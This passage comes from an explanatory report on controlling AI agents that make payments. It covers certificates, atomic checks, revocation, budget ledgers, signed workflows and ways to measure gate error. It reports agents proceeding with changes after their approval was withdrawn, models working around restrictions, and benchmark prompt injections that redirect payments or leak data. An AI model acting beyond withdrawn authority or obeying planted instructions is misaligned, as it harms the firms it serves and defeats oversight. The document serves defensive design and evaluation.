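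The most reliable way to make the certificate bind at the moment of execution is to give the credentials that move money only to the executor, the program that sends instructions to the bank. Rhodes and Kang (2026) prove a related result about records in *Proof of Execution*. If only the executor's credentials can make lasting changes, the executor must obtain a sealed receipt from a separate recorder before each change, and nobody has compromised the recorder's signing key, then every change has a record that predates it. The result no longer holds if a password for those credentials leaks, because whoever has it could make changes without a receipt.

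The executor itself has to check the certificate, because exclusive credentials are not enough if it does whatever the agent asks. The bank should accept the company's automated payments only from the executor's key. Clerks may still need to pay by hand during an outage, and they should use separate credentials with their own approval rules.

Enforcing limits outside the model is a stronger control than instructing the agent to use only the approved route. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes its models taking unintended actions on real websites, including working around restrictions.

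### The checks, in order

When the executor receives a certificate, it should make seven checks.

| Check | What the executor confirms on Wednesday | What could get through without it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | This certifier may approve supplier payments of this size | A certificate from a program that checks only limits |
| Signature | The certifier's key signed this text, and nobody has altered it | A forged or edited certificate |
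| Exact action | The bank message has the same hash as the approved one | A payment to another account |
| Scope | The certificate covers this company, this kind of payment and this executor | A certificate from the test system |
| Expiry | It is 10:10, and the certificate lasts until 10:15 | A certificate from last week |
| Revocation | Nobody has withdrawn the approval or the agent's mandate | A payment the manager has since stopped |
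| Current state | The invoice is unpaid, the certificate is unused and the daily limit has room | A second payment of the same invoice |

The executor should compute the hash from the message it is about to send. If it accepted a hash from the agent, the agent could submit a different payment with the hash of the approved one. *The Missing Protocol Layer for the Agentic Internet* (Das, 2026) recommends this recalculation and keeps slow work, such as risk assessment, out of the final step. The document is an individual Internet-Draft for a patent-pending design and reports no tests.

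Several real products have failed to match the approval to the exact action. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 security advisories for three agent products, all for faults the vendors have since fixed. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. For example, a user approved the command on the screen and the product ran it with hidden arguments. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after a change that should have ended it, such as someone rewriting an approved script. None of these cases involved payments, but an approval screen that hides the account number would have the same fault.

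Checks can also fail when each one relies on a different approval. Suppose the manager approves the invoice with the old account on Monday and never withdraws that approval. On Tuesday the manager approves the new account, then withdraws the second approval. If a program checks separately whether there is a live approval and whether any approval names the new account, both checks will pass, the first because of Monday's approval and the second because of Tuesday's. Santos-Grueiro calls this "evidence pooling" and requires every fact to belong to the same justification.

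### Between approval and use

A certificate can pass every check and become invalid a moment later. If the manager withdraws approval after the last check but before the executor sends the message, the company makes a payment that is no longer authorised. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applied the idea to AI agents and proposed joining vulnerable pairs of tool calls into one, so that nothing could happen between them.

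Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents notice such changes by themselves. Five models worked on 18 tasks under instructions that allowed them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner of the approval or the record changed something. The agent either received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the status. The table shows how many of 36 runs ended with the agent making an unauthorised change.

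| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Fable has smaller totals because Anthropic's API refused some of its runs. The first column is slightly unfair to the models because their tools could reveal only 14 of the 36 changes. Even in those 14 cases, GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead 8 times and Sonnet 9 times. The stronger models obeyed a withdrawal almost every time they were told about it. When given a status tool, GPT-5.6 Sol usually checked it, while Sonnet often didn't.

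The remedy is to make the last check and the payment a single indivisible, or atomic, step. If one database holds both the approval and the payment queue, the executor can lock both, check the approval and release the payment before anyone can change either. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, services that did this refused every unauthorised change, but this was guaranteed because they applied the same rule that the researcher used to label the results. The more informative finding is that the system added less than a millisecond on average, compared with a simpler direct check, to an operation that took 47 to 57 milliseconds.

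A company can't lock its bank's database, so there will still be a moment after which it can no longer withdraw a payment. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) defines this moment as the last local decision after which the effect can proceed without another authorisation decision. For an invoice, that may be when the executor sends the message or, if the bank holds payments for approval, when someone releases the payment. Das would put the final check at the component that first sends the payment into irrevocable settlement.

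### How long a permission should last

When approvals and payments are in separate systems, the approval system can issue a short-lived, single-use permission. The executor marks it as used in the same step that releases the payment. Santos-Grueiro proves that if the permission lasts *τ* and each system's clock is within *ε* of the correct time, the executor can use it at most *τ* + 2*ε* after issue. For a 15-minute permission and clocks accurate to a second, that is 15 minutes and 2 seconds. During that time, the permission can remain usable even after the manager has withdrawn the approval.

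A short life matters more for agents than for people because agents act faster. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, gives a simple bound for a reusable credential that nobody can recall before it expires:

unauthorised actions ≤ speed × remaining lifetime

In Parakhin's simulation, an agent that made 100 calls per time step with a credential lasting 60 steps made 6,000 unauthorised calls after revocation. Sending revocation notices immediately still allowed 500, because each notice took five steps to arrive. A credential limited to 50 calls allowed 50, however fast the agent worked.

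An invoice agent that sends two payments a minute could make 2,880 payments on a credential that lasts a day, 30 on one that lasts 15 minutes, and only one on a single-use certificate. Limiting uses is therefore safer than relying on expiry alone, but the certificate also needs a maximum amount, because one payment can be very large.

Revocation works only if the executor knows about it. In Das's design, the system keeps a number that goes up whenever someone revokes an authority, and the executor refuses any certificate with an old number. If a network fault cuts the executor off, its copy of the number may be out of date, and it may accept a certificate it should refuse. Das recommends a live lookup for the most consequential actions.

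An executor that can't get an answer should refuse to pay. Staff will be tempted to switch off the check during an outage, and Das warns against systems that switch it off automatically without telling anyone. For most invoices refusal does little harm, since a supplier can usually wait an hour. A trading firm that needs to close a losing position may suffer more from a delay, so it should decide in advance who can authorise an exception.

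### Two payments and one limit

Two valid certificates can together break a limit, as with the two 30,000-euro payments proposed at the same time, unless the certifier reserves the money for the first. *Global Coherence* (2026) offers a fixed share for each agent as an alternative to a shared total, but one agent then can't use what another leaves unspent.

If the agents share one total, the certifier must check it and reserve the money in one step. Otherwise, two programs may each read the total before either updates it, and both may go ahead when there is room for only one. *Agent libOS* (2026) distinguishes a reservation from a preliminary check, which holds nothing. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested this problem with agents that shared a budget for using language models. Without a lock, they overspent in all 30 trials. A properly locked counter prevented any overspending without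 requiring more capable agents. Khan also links the same fault to 11 incidents in a catalogue of budget overruns, although these concern the cost of running agents, not payments to suppliers.

Reservations create another problem when the bank doesn't reply. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how a refund can create money that was never in the budget. In a euro version of their example, a company allows two agents to spend 50,000 euros each.

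1. Agent B spends its 50,000.
2. Agent A sends a payment of 50,000, but the bank's reply gets lost.
3. The software managing the agents stops waiting, assumes the payment failed and returns A's 50,000 to the shared budget.
4. Agent B spends the returned money.
5. A's original payment goes through.

The agents have now spent 150,000 euros out of 100,000. Zhu and Wang's solution is to keep the money reserved until there is authenticated evidence of what happened. Their ledger must always satisfy

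available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

Here "in transit" means moving between agents, "quarantined" means sent with an unknown outcome, and "committed" means spent. If nobody can ever establish the outcome, the system writes off that part of the budget as forfeited. *AID-Guard* (2026) follows the same principle and never treats a missing response as proof that nothing happened.

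The executor should therefore ask the bank about the original payment before it tries again. If it resends the instruction, it should use the same reference number so that the bank can recognise a duplicate, because a new number could make the retry look like payment for a second invoice.

Zhu and Wang tested their design with simulated crashes, lost messages and late replies, and it kept to the budget in every schedule they ran, but they haven't deployed it. The drawback is that uncertain payments tie up part of the limit. A lost reply about the 48,200-euro payment could prevent the agent from paying other suppliers that day, even if the bank had rejected the payment.

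### When the action differs from the certificate

Authorising the right payment doesn't guarantee that the right payment takes place. A tool may round an amount, or the bank may return an unexpected result. Liu Yanglet and colleagues address this with a fourth axiom, execution conformance. Let *τ*<sub>prop</sub> be the certified trace and *τ*<sub>real</sub> the trace of what happened. Either

Conform(*τ*<sub>real</sub>, *τ*<sub>prop</sub>) = 1

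or the executor halts, rolls back or escalates before any irreversible action. The axiom also requires conformance to preserve permissibility:

*τ*<sub>prop</sub> ∈ *L*<sub>Π</sub> and Conform(*τ*<sub>real</sub>, *τ*<sub>prop</sub>) = 1 ⇒ *τ*<sub>real</sub> ∈ *L*<sub>Π</sub>

The resulting theorem is that every completed trace is permissible. The certified trace is permissible by the earlier theorem. If execution continues to the end, the completed trace conforms to the certified one and is therefore permissible too.

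The main difficulty is defining "conform". Suppose the company treats a payment within 1% of the certified amount as conforming. The agents have already paid out 201,800 euros today, so a certified payment of 48,200 would bring the day's total to the limit of 250,000. A payment of 48,682 would also conform, but it would exceed the limit by 482 euros. The second part of the axiom rules out such a definition. The company could require an exact amount or, as Zhu and Wang do, reserve the largest amount that the action could cost.

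The right response to a difference depends on when the system detects it.

| What differs | When the system detects it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The bank message has another account or amount | Before sending | Halt |
| The bank can't match the supplier's name to the account | Before release | Escalate to a person |
| The bank holds a pending payment with the wrong date | Before release | Cancel it and propose a corrected payment |
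| The agent marks the wrong invoice as paid | After payment | Reverse the entry and check later payments |
| The money has gone to the wrong account | After settlement | Stop the agent and ask the bank to try to recover the money |

In the last case, the system has already broken the axiom. A recall request may recover the money, but only if the bank and the recipient cooperate and the money is still there. Zhu and Wang likewise consider compensation, a second action that offsets the first, weaker than prevention for irreversible payments.

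For payments, the comparison must therefore happen before release. It is safest for the executor itself to write the bank message from the account and amount in the certificate, so that the agent cannot alter them on the way. The bank's confirmation is still useful because it can reveal a fault before the next payment.

### Proof of Execution

Rhodes and Kang at AlphaBitCore built a system that checks whether a whole run stayed within its authority. They describe an execution as three objects, (*C*, *T*, *R*).

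*C* is the contract. It specifies the person or organisation the agent acts for, the actions the agent may take, the policy version, the period of validity and where to look up revocations.

*T* is the event record. Each event identifies the contract, the action, the gateway's decision and any resulting change. It also includes a hash of the previous event, so removing or altering an event breaks the chain.

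*R* is the replay context, which contains what someone would need to rerun the process, such as the model version, the policy and the external data the agent received.

A program accepts the execution if the three objects are well formed and five conditions, or invariants, hold.

| Invariant | What must be true | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Authorised start | A signed approval under a current contract precedes every effect | The agent starts work under an expired contract |
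| 2. Authorised action | Each effect has its own signed approval that covers it | The agent may look up a share price but places an order |
| 3. No effect after refusal | Nothing that follows from a refused action changes anything | The gateway refuses an order, but a trade appears anyway |
| 4. Intact history | The events are signed, in order and correctly linked | Someone replaces a price in the record |
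| 5. Matching inputs | The recorded inputs match the hash made at the time | The replay uses a different policy version |

The second invariant is only as strict as the approval. If the gateway approves "pay suppliers", a payment to a thief's account satisfies it. For invoices, the approval would have to specify the account and amount.

The main result concerns an attacker who tries to produce an execution that passes these checks but breaks one of the promises behind them, such as making an unauthorised payment. It rests on seven assumptions:

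- Nobody can forge the signatures.
- Nobody can find two records with the same hash.
- There is one logical gateway, and its signing key is safe.
- The recorder and its key are safe.
- Every effect has a sealed record before it happens.
- Every step declares all the inputs it used.
- The recorder's clock never runs backwards.

If these hold apart from occasional failures of the last three, the attacker's chance of success is at most

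negl(*λ*) + *ε*<sub>tc</sub> + *ε*<sub>dep</sub> + *ε*<sub>clock</sub>

The first term is the chance of breaking the cryptography, which is negligible. The other three are the chances of a missing record, an undeclared input and a clock error. If one payment in a thousand could go unrecorded, the bound could never be better than one in a thousand, however strong the signatures. A company's task is to make the last three terms small, and exclusive credentials are the main way to reduce the chance of a missing record.

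Rhodes and Kang measured the added time in a prototype on one computer, averaging 1,000 runs of each workload.

| Workload | Without the system | With it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 4.1 ms | 6.8 ms | 65.9% |
| Five steps in sequence | 18.4 ms | 20.9 ms | 13.6% |
| Batch of 50 in parallel | 61.2 ms | 63.9 ms | 4.4% |

The delay is about 2.7 milliseconds for a single action and nearly the same for the batch, so the percentages differ mostly because the workloads differ. This delay is trivial for a supplier payment. A complicated policy would take longer to check, and the researchers have not yet tested a system spread over several computers. A record of eight events takes only about 1.1 kilobytes after compression, although the stored inputs can take far more space.

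The prototype rejected every attempt to bypass the gateway or alter the record, in 10,000 trials of each. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that this result was guaranteed, because such attacks break an invariant by construction. The trials didn't include a stolen key or a payment that left no record.

If an execution passes, the system issues an Execution Attestation Certificate, which confirms that the run followed the rules. The system issues it after the action, so it cannot serve as the execution certificate that the gate needs before a payment. In Proof of Execution, permission comes from the gateway's signed approval, which precedes the action.

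The attestation can still authorise later work. For example, if one agent confirms a supplier's new bank details, the system could require an attestation of that run before another agent may propose a payment. An attestation of the payment itself helps an auditor establish what happened, but it does not show that the contract was sensible.

### Signing the steps of a company report

Where the steps are known in advance, staff can sign them before the agent starts. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for company workflows. In its main example, one agent drafts a quarterly financial report from figures in the ledger, payroll and tax databases, people review it, and another agent submits it to the executive committee. An attacker who can write to the tax database could plant an instruction to e-mail confidential figures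 to an outsider.

The system works as follows:

1. Staff list the permitted steps, with the tool for each step and the values it may use.
2. A program adds to each step a hash of the next one. Staff then sign a header containing the hash of the first step and the number of steps, so that one signature protects the whole list.
3. When the workflow starts, the system checks the signature. It then verifies and releases one step at a time.
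4. The agent proposes a tool call, and an ordinary program compares it with the released step.
5. If they match, the call goes ahead and the next step becomes available. If not, the system blocks the call.

The planted e-mail would fail because no signed step permits it. Conformance is checked before the action, and the comparison depends on the kind of data. Account numbers must match character for character, while invoice items may appear in any order as long as none is missing or duplicated.

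Weng and colleagues tested the design on 85 cases in which an attacker tried to change a financial instruction without changing the tool, for example by turning an $85 utility bill into a $500 payment to someone else. Without protection, the attack succeeded in 51.8% of cases with DeepSeek-Chat and in all cases with GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5 Reasoning appeared much safer at 9.4%, but it produced only 12 usable instructions, 8 of which contained the attacker's values. With protection, no attack succeeded against any of the three models.

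In a separate test of 30 office tasks, the protection made the agent somewhat less useful when there was no attack, reducing the number of tasks it fully completed from 5 to 4. Under attack, the agent completed 1 task without protection and 4 with it, and the number of tasks in which it followed the attacker fell from 6 to 0. These numbers are too small to estimate precisely how much the protection reduces usefulness, and a better agent would complete more tasks in every condition.

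This design's signed list restricts what the agent can do at each step, while Proof of Execution's attestation lets someone check the whole run later. A signed list suits a quarterly report, which follows nearly the same steps each time, but it suits invoices less well because staff can't sign the account and amount for an invoice that hasn't arrived. They could sign a general procedure in advance, but each payment would still need its own execution certificate.

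Neither design can verify that the figures are true. If someone has falsified the ledger, the agent can follow every signed step and still submit a false report. When a step fails, Weng and colleagues' system blocks later steps but does not undo completed ones. Submission should therefore come last, after every check that could stop it.

### Proving a condition without revealing the data

Zero-knowledge proofs are for cases where the party that must check a condition isn't allowed to see the data, such as a broker checking that an order keeps a fund within a 20% cap on one sector.

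The bank that holds the fund's shares could sign a cryptographic commitment, a code that fixes the data on the fund's current holdings without revealing it. The fund would then compute a proof that those holdings, together with the proposed order, stay within the 20% cap. The broker would check the proof against the code and the bank's signature. It would learn that the order satisfies the cap, but not how close the fund is to it.

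The bank's signature matters because the proof shows only that the condition holds for the committed data. Without a reliable source, the fund could commit to invented holdings and produce a valid proof about them. The commitment must also be recent and account for other pending orders. Otherwise the fund could prove separately that each of two orders is within the cap, even though together they would exceed it.

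This method is worth considering when the checker is outside the firm, the data are confidential and the rule is exact enough for a program to apply. It works for numerical limits and for checking that a customer is not on a restricted list, but not for deciding whether an investment is suitable, because that requires judgement.

A simpler method is often available. If both sides trust the bank that holds the shares, the bank can check the cap itself and sign a short statement that the order complies. Zero-knowledge proofs are most useful when no single party is both trusted by the two sides and allowed to see all the data.

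Zero-knowledge proofs for agents are still only proposals. Liu Yanglet and colleagues suggest using them to show that an agent stayed within its permitted number of database queries, without disclosing the queries, but they give no measurements of speed or cost. Rhodes and Kang list a zero-knowledge version of their attestation as open work. A firm that wants to use such a proof at the gate would first have to find out whether it can produce one before the price or the account balance changes.

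## Measuring whether the gate works and what it costs

A gate that no agent can bypass may still let through a payment to a thief or hold up one to an honest supplier. A firm can count both kinds of error if it can determine afterwards which proposals the policy allowed. Liu Yanglet and colleagues define four rates for this purpose but have not measured them on a real system.

### Four rates and the identity that links them

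Each rate is a share of all the actions that the agent proposes.

| Rate | Symbol | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden proposals | *g* | Proposals that break the policy, whatever the certifier decides |
| Unsafe certification | *u* | Forbidden proposals that the certifier approves |
| Missed certification | *m* | Permitted proposals that the certifier refuses or escalates |
| Executed proposals | *y* | Everything the certifier approves, assuming that it then goes ahead |

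The policy permits a share 1 − *g* of the proposals. The certifier misses *m* of these, so it approves 1 − *g* − *m* correctly. Adding the forbidden proposals that it approves by mistake gives

*y* = 1 − *g* − *m* + *u*

Because *u* has a plus sign, a careless certifier raises the share of proposals that execute. A firm that judged its gate by how smoothly payments went through would therefore count some of the gate's worst mistakes as successes.

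Suppose an invoice agent makes 10,000 proposals, of which 400 are forbidden. The certifier approves 20 of the forbidden proposals and stops 600 of the 9,600 permitted ones.

| | Approved | Refused or escalated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | 9,000 | 600 | 9,600 |
| Forbidden | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Total | 9,020 | 980 | 10,000 |

Here *g* is 4%, *m* is 6% and *u* is 0.2%, so *y* = 1 − 0.04 − 0.06 + 0.002 = 0.902, or 9,020 proposals. Of the 9,020 payments that execute, 20 are forbidden (*u*/*y*, or 0.22%). Of the 9,600 permitted proposals, 9,000 pass (93.75%).

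The 0.22% figure depends on the agent as well as the certifier. This certifier approves 5% of forbidden proposals (*u*/*g*). At that rate, if a better agent made only 40 forbidden proposals, about 2 would get through. If fraudsters targeted the company and 4,000 of the 10,000 proposals were forbidden, 200 would get through, and 3.4% of executed payments would be forbidden. A firm comparing certifiers should therefore ask for both rates.

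In live use, the 600 mistaken refusals are easy to find because suppliers complain about them. The 20 bad payments are harder to find because they look like the other 9,000. An auditor who checked a random 300 of the 9,020 executed payments would have about an even chance of missing all 20. The firm can also plant proposals it knows are forbidden and count how many the certifier approves, as long as it stops those proposals before they reach the bank.

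### What each kind of error costs

Liu Yanglet and colleagues add *u* and *m* to get a single distance between the certifier and the policy, 6.2% in this example. This gives a delayed payment the same weight as a stolen one, so a firm would do better to put a price on each.

Suppose a forbidden payment costs the company 2,000 euros on average, after any recovery, and a clerk paid 60 euros an hour needs ten minutes to review a refusal. The 20 forbidden payments that got through then cost 40,000 euros. The clerk doesn't know which refusals are mistakes, so all 980 have to be reviewed, which costs 9,800 euros, including 6,000 for the 600 mistaken ones. The total is 49,800 euros, compared with 800,000 if all 400 forbidden payments had gone out.

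The same amounts indicate how strict to make the rules. At 2,000 euros per forbidden payment and 10 euros per review, a stricter rule is worthwhile if it causes fewer than 200 extra reviews for each additional forbidden payment it stops. If most forbidden payments were duplicates that suppliers refunded, at a cost of 50 euros each, the limit would fall to five. An average can mislead, because a single 48,200-euro payment to a thief would cost more than the 40,000 euros assumed for all 20 forbidden payments. The firm should therefore do the calculation separately for each type and size of payment.

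Reviews can also release payments that the gate correctly refused. If the clerks could override any refusal and were as accurate as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers were with the best display, they would release about 92 of the 380 forbidden payments, compared with the 20 that the certifier missed. They would also leave about 85 of the 600 permitted payments blocked. Clerks should therefore not be able to override a definite breach, such as an exceeded limit, and should need new evidence, such as a phone call to the supplier, to release any other refused payment.

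### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose a vendor claims that its certifier approves fewer than one in 1,000 forbidden payments. If a tester submits *n* independent forbidden cases and the certifier refuses them all, the upper limit on its error rate at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*, as with shadow running (3 is approximately −ln 0.05). Showing a rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

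Only forbidden cases count towards the 3,000. In the example, 4% of proposals are forbidden, so the firm would need 75,000 proposals to reach that number. At 1,000 invoices a month, that would take more than six years.

Testers usually write forbidden cases themselves to avoid the wait, but this invalidates the 3/*n* bound, which requires cases that are independent and resemble those the certifier will meet in use. Hand-written cases include only what the testers thought of, and 3,000 variations on a changed account number may all test the same few lines of code. With real attackers there is no fixed error rate to estimate, because a certifier that wrongly approves only one trick in 1,000 will approve every attack once thieves discover that trick and use nothing else.

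In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) shows how much the assumption of independence can matter. A payment gate let through no forbidden transfers in 69,297 simulated runs. If every run were independent, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.0043%. But the attacks came from only 790 sessions in which people had tried to trick a simulated bank, and attacks from the same session tend to be similar. Uchibeke therefore prefers a bound of 3/790, or 0.38%, almost 90 times higher. The higher bound seems right, since a single session accounted for 67 of the 140 forbidden transfers that went through without the gate.

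### Why agreement with one's own rules proves little

Having many test cases also helps little if the same people wrote both the rules and the expected answers, as Tang and colleagues did for their 616 cases. A program generated 576 of them by combining six variables, such as the age of the evidence, the state of the market and the size of the trade. Another 28 are hand-written, and the other 12 pair types of receipt with gates to check that each gate accepts only its own type.

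The policy refuses 587 of these cases and allows 29. The prototype made the same decisions as a separate reference program and passed 22 software tests.

Such agreement can hide a mistake in the rules. Suppose a company means to cap single payments at 50,000 euros, but someone types 500,000 into the specification. The program then approves a payment of 400,000 euros. The answer key marks that as correct because it comes from the same specification, and agreement is 100%. Ten thousand more cases from that specification would not reveal the mistake. The test is worth running because it would catch an error in how the cap was programmed, but it can't show that the cap is right.

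Consistency over time has a similar weakness. Han found that an AI system for credit applications could reproduce its decisions perfectly after it had lost the ability to tell applicants apart.

The 29 permitted cases would also be too few to establish a low rate of mistaken refusals. Even if they were a random sample of real work and the gate made no mistakes on them, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. The favourable review of the gate for customer messages doesn't establish the rate either, because the platform disclosed no figures. Tang and colleagues list mistaken refusals and delay among the things still to measure.

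They propose to replay real cases labelled by independent reviewers, and they state in advance what would count against their design, such as a trade that went ahead after a condition on its receipt had failed. This is the right kind of test. For invoices, the firm could ask someone who knows the payment policy but has not seen the certifier's code to label a few hundred past proposals, then compare those labels with the certifier's decisions.

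### Financial agents tested with and without a gate

Several benchmarks from 2026 put financial agents into simulated workflows and attack them. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 31 such workflows, including lending, insurance and payments, with databases that the agent can change. An attack succeeds only if it produces a forbidden result in the workflow, such as an improper approval. The benchmark includes 107 weaknesses modelled on real regulatory violations, eight attack techniques for each, and 107 legitimate cases.

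Without added guards, the attacks' success rate ranged from 6.7% against Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50.0% against Qwen3-Max. If an attacker can try all eight techniques, at least one worked on 26% of the weaknesses with Haiku and 86% with Qwen3-Max. The models tested are well behind today's best, but the gap between the two measures is a good reason not to judge a gate by its average performance against single attempts.

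*FinHarness* (Jia, Liu et al., 2026) used FinVault to compare guards around an agent running on GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model. The FinHarness guard scores the risk of each proposed tool call and has a language model judge the call before it runs. It also gives the agent its warnings so the agent can change its plan. The table includes two stricter guards that the researchers adapted from earlier work.

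| Guard | Attacks that succeeded, of 107 | Legitimate cases approved, of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance instructions only | 41 | 44 |
| FinHarness | 16 | 42 |
| FinHarness with the stronger judge at every step | 9 | 40 |
| Adapted GuardAgent | 3 | 9 |
| Adapted InferAct | 1 | 9 |

InferAct did best against attacks, but it cut approvals of legitimate cases from 44 to 9, which would make it close to useless in an accounts department. Even without a guard, the agent approved fewer than half of the legitimate cases, so the agent accounts for most of the legitimate cases left unapproved in the FinHarness rows. Each case ran only once, so differences of two or three cases mean little.

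*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) replaced the judge with fixed rules. A language model reads the written policy once and drafts the rules. An ordinary program repairs or discards those that could never work, such as a rule that blocks customers from logging in until they have logged in. The gate applies the remaining rules without a model. In a simulated bank, three rules reduced the attackers' success from 46.5% of 288 runs to zero. With no attack under way, the agent's success on legitimate tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. There were only 16 different tasks, so the 95% interval for the change is wide, from 20.8 points worse to 2.1 points better.

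The gate certified some unsafe payments even though the benchmark counted zero successful attacks. In 8 of the 288 runs, the planted instruction led the agent to pay someone the user had paid before but had not asked to pay now. The gate approved these payments because it treats any payment to a known recipient as requested, and the benchmark did not count them because the attacker received nothing. With another model, Llama 3.3 70B, this happened in 11 of 140 runs and moved $41,250 of simulated money.

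The same gate blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. It would block a payment to a supplier's new account for the same reason. The rule against fraud therefore delays legitimate payments until someone confirms the account number.

Uchibeke's test is the largest and uses more recent models. It replayed 4,371 attacks, which people had written for a competition with $6,500 in prizes, against 14 models. When the policy allowed payments only to certain recipients, the models without the gate sent money to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs (0.18%). Five of the 14 models never did. With the gate, no money went to a forbidden recipient in 69,297 runs, and 25,370 of those runs still included a completed payment. The gate denied 187 of 25,640 transfer requests, 148 of them because the recipient was not on the list of allowed recipients.

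This zero was close to guaranteed, because the gate and the scoring check the recipient against the same list. The test shows that the check worked as intended while the agents kept making payments. But every request came from an attack, so the test doesn't measure how often the gate would refuse legitimate work. Uchibeke founded the company that makes the gate, and has published the data so that others can check the counts.

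*u* is a share of all proposals, but the attack sets contain no ordinary work, so none of these success rates is a value of *u*. To convert them, a firm needs to know how often it is attacked. If one invoice in 1,000 carried an attack and 15% of attacks succeeded, as they did with FinHarness, about 1.5 invoices in 10,000 would lead to a forbidden payment. The 15% is an average over the attacks in the benchmark, so the rate could be higher against a determined thief, who would choose the attacks that work.

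### What Zafin learned from its own agents

Field evidence is scarcer. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap and colleagues, 2026) studied 49 requests to change the software of Zafin, a company that serves banks. All six researchers work at Zafin, and the agents ran on its platform. The agents had restricted permissions, people could review their work at set points, and the platform logged every action.

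The developers and their supervisors estimated that the agents saved an average of 38% of the effort on 30 changes to a complex pricing system and 76% on 19 changes to a simpler application for negotiating deals, or 53% overall. People intervened an average of 2.9 times per request.

Nobody made the same 49 changes without agents for comparison, so the savings are estimates based on the judgement of employees of the company that sells the platform. The agents were also never run without the controls, which would have shown what burden the controls added. The study reports that the controls stayed in place throughout, but it does not count the harmful changes they stopped or the useful ones they delayed, so a reader can't calculate any of the four rates. Daya and colleagues call their results descriptive and acknowledge that they did not measure quality.

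The study is reasonable evidence that developers can get useful work from agents under such controls. It is weak evidence about payments, because a company can test a software change before releasing it and can often reverse it afterwards.

### Whether certification costs too much

For a bank that handles millions of small payments, checking them all could cost more than the mistakes. Liu Yanglet and colleagues accept that fully certifying every trace may be infeasible. Besides their risk tiers, they suggest starting with high-stakes actions and reusing evidence from earlier certificates. The available measurements help show which parts of the cost matter.

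Checks run by an ordinary program add very little delay. The NOMOS rules took about 3 microseconds per decision, Uchibeke reports a median of 53 milliseconds for the payment gate, and Proof of Execution added less than 3 milliseconds to a single action. Checks by a language model take longer. In Yu and colleagues' tests on airline customer service, having a model check each change lengthened the average run by 74%, from 21.3 to 37.1 seconds, with no significant difference in how many tasks the agent completed. A delay of about 16 seconds could ruin a trade but wouldn't matter for an invoice due in 30 days.

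Mistaken refusals are more expensive, and a single bad rule can cause most of them. In an early version of NOMOS for a telephone company, one rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in runs where the agent had completed its task. Yu and colleagues found the problem by testing the rule on recorded runs. A firm can do the same with last month's correct payments before it switches on a new rule. This test costs almost nothing, but it can't show which forbidden payments the rule would miss.

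Staff time is probably the largest running cost. In the example, 980 reviews of ten minutes each take about 163 hours, compared with 833 hours if clerks had spent five minutes on each of the 10,000 invoices. The firm can reduce the 163 hours by finding out why the certifier refuses permitted payments. If many refusals occur because delivery records arrive a day late, for instance, the certifier can try again the next day without involving anyone. None of these studies measured the cost of building a gate and keeping its rules up to date, which could matter more than review time for a small company.

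The objection is partly right for very small payments. Of the 980 proposals that the certifier stopped, 380 (about 39%) were forbidden. If the company would lose the full amount of any forbidden payment, releasing a refused 12-euro payment without a review has an expected cost of about 4.70 euros, less than the 10 euros for the review. The break-even point is a payment of about 26 euros. For a refused payment of 48,200 euros, the expected loss is nearly 18,700 euros, far more than the cost of a ten-minute review.

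A company that released small payments in this way would need a daily cap on their total, because a thief could otherwise split a large payment into many small ones. It also couldn't apply the exception to legal prohibitions such as sanctions, where the cost of a breach can be far greater than the payment.
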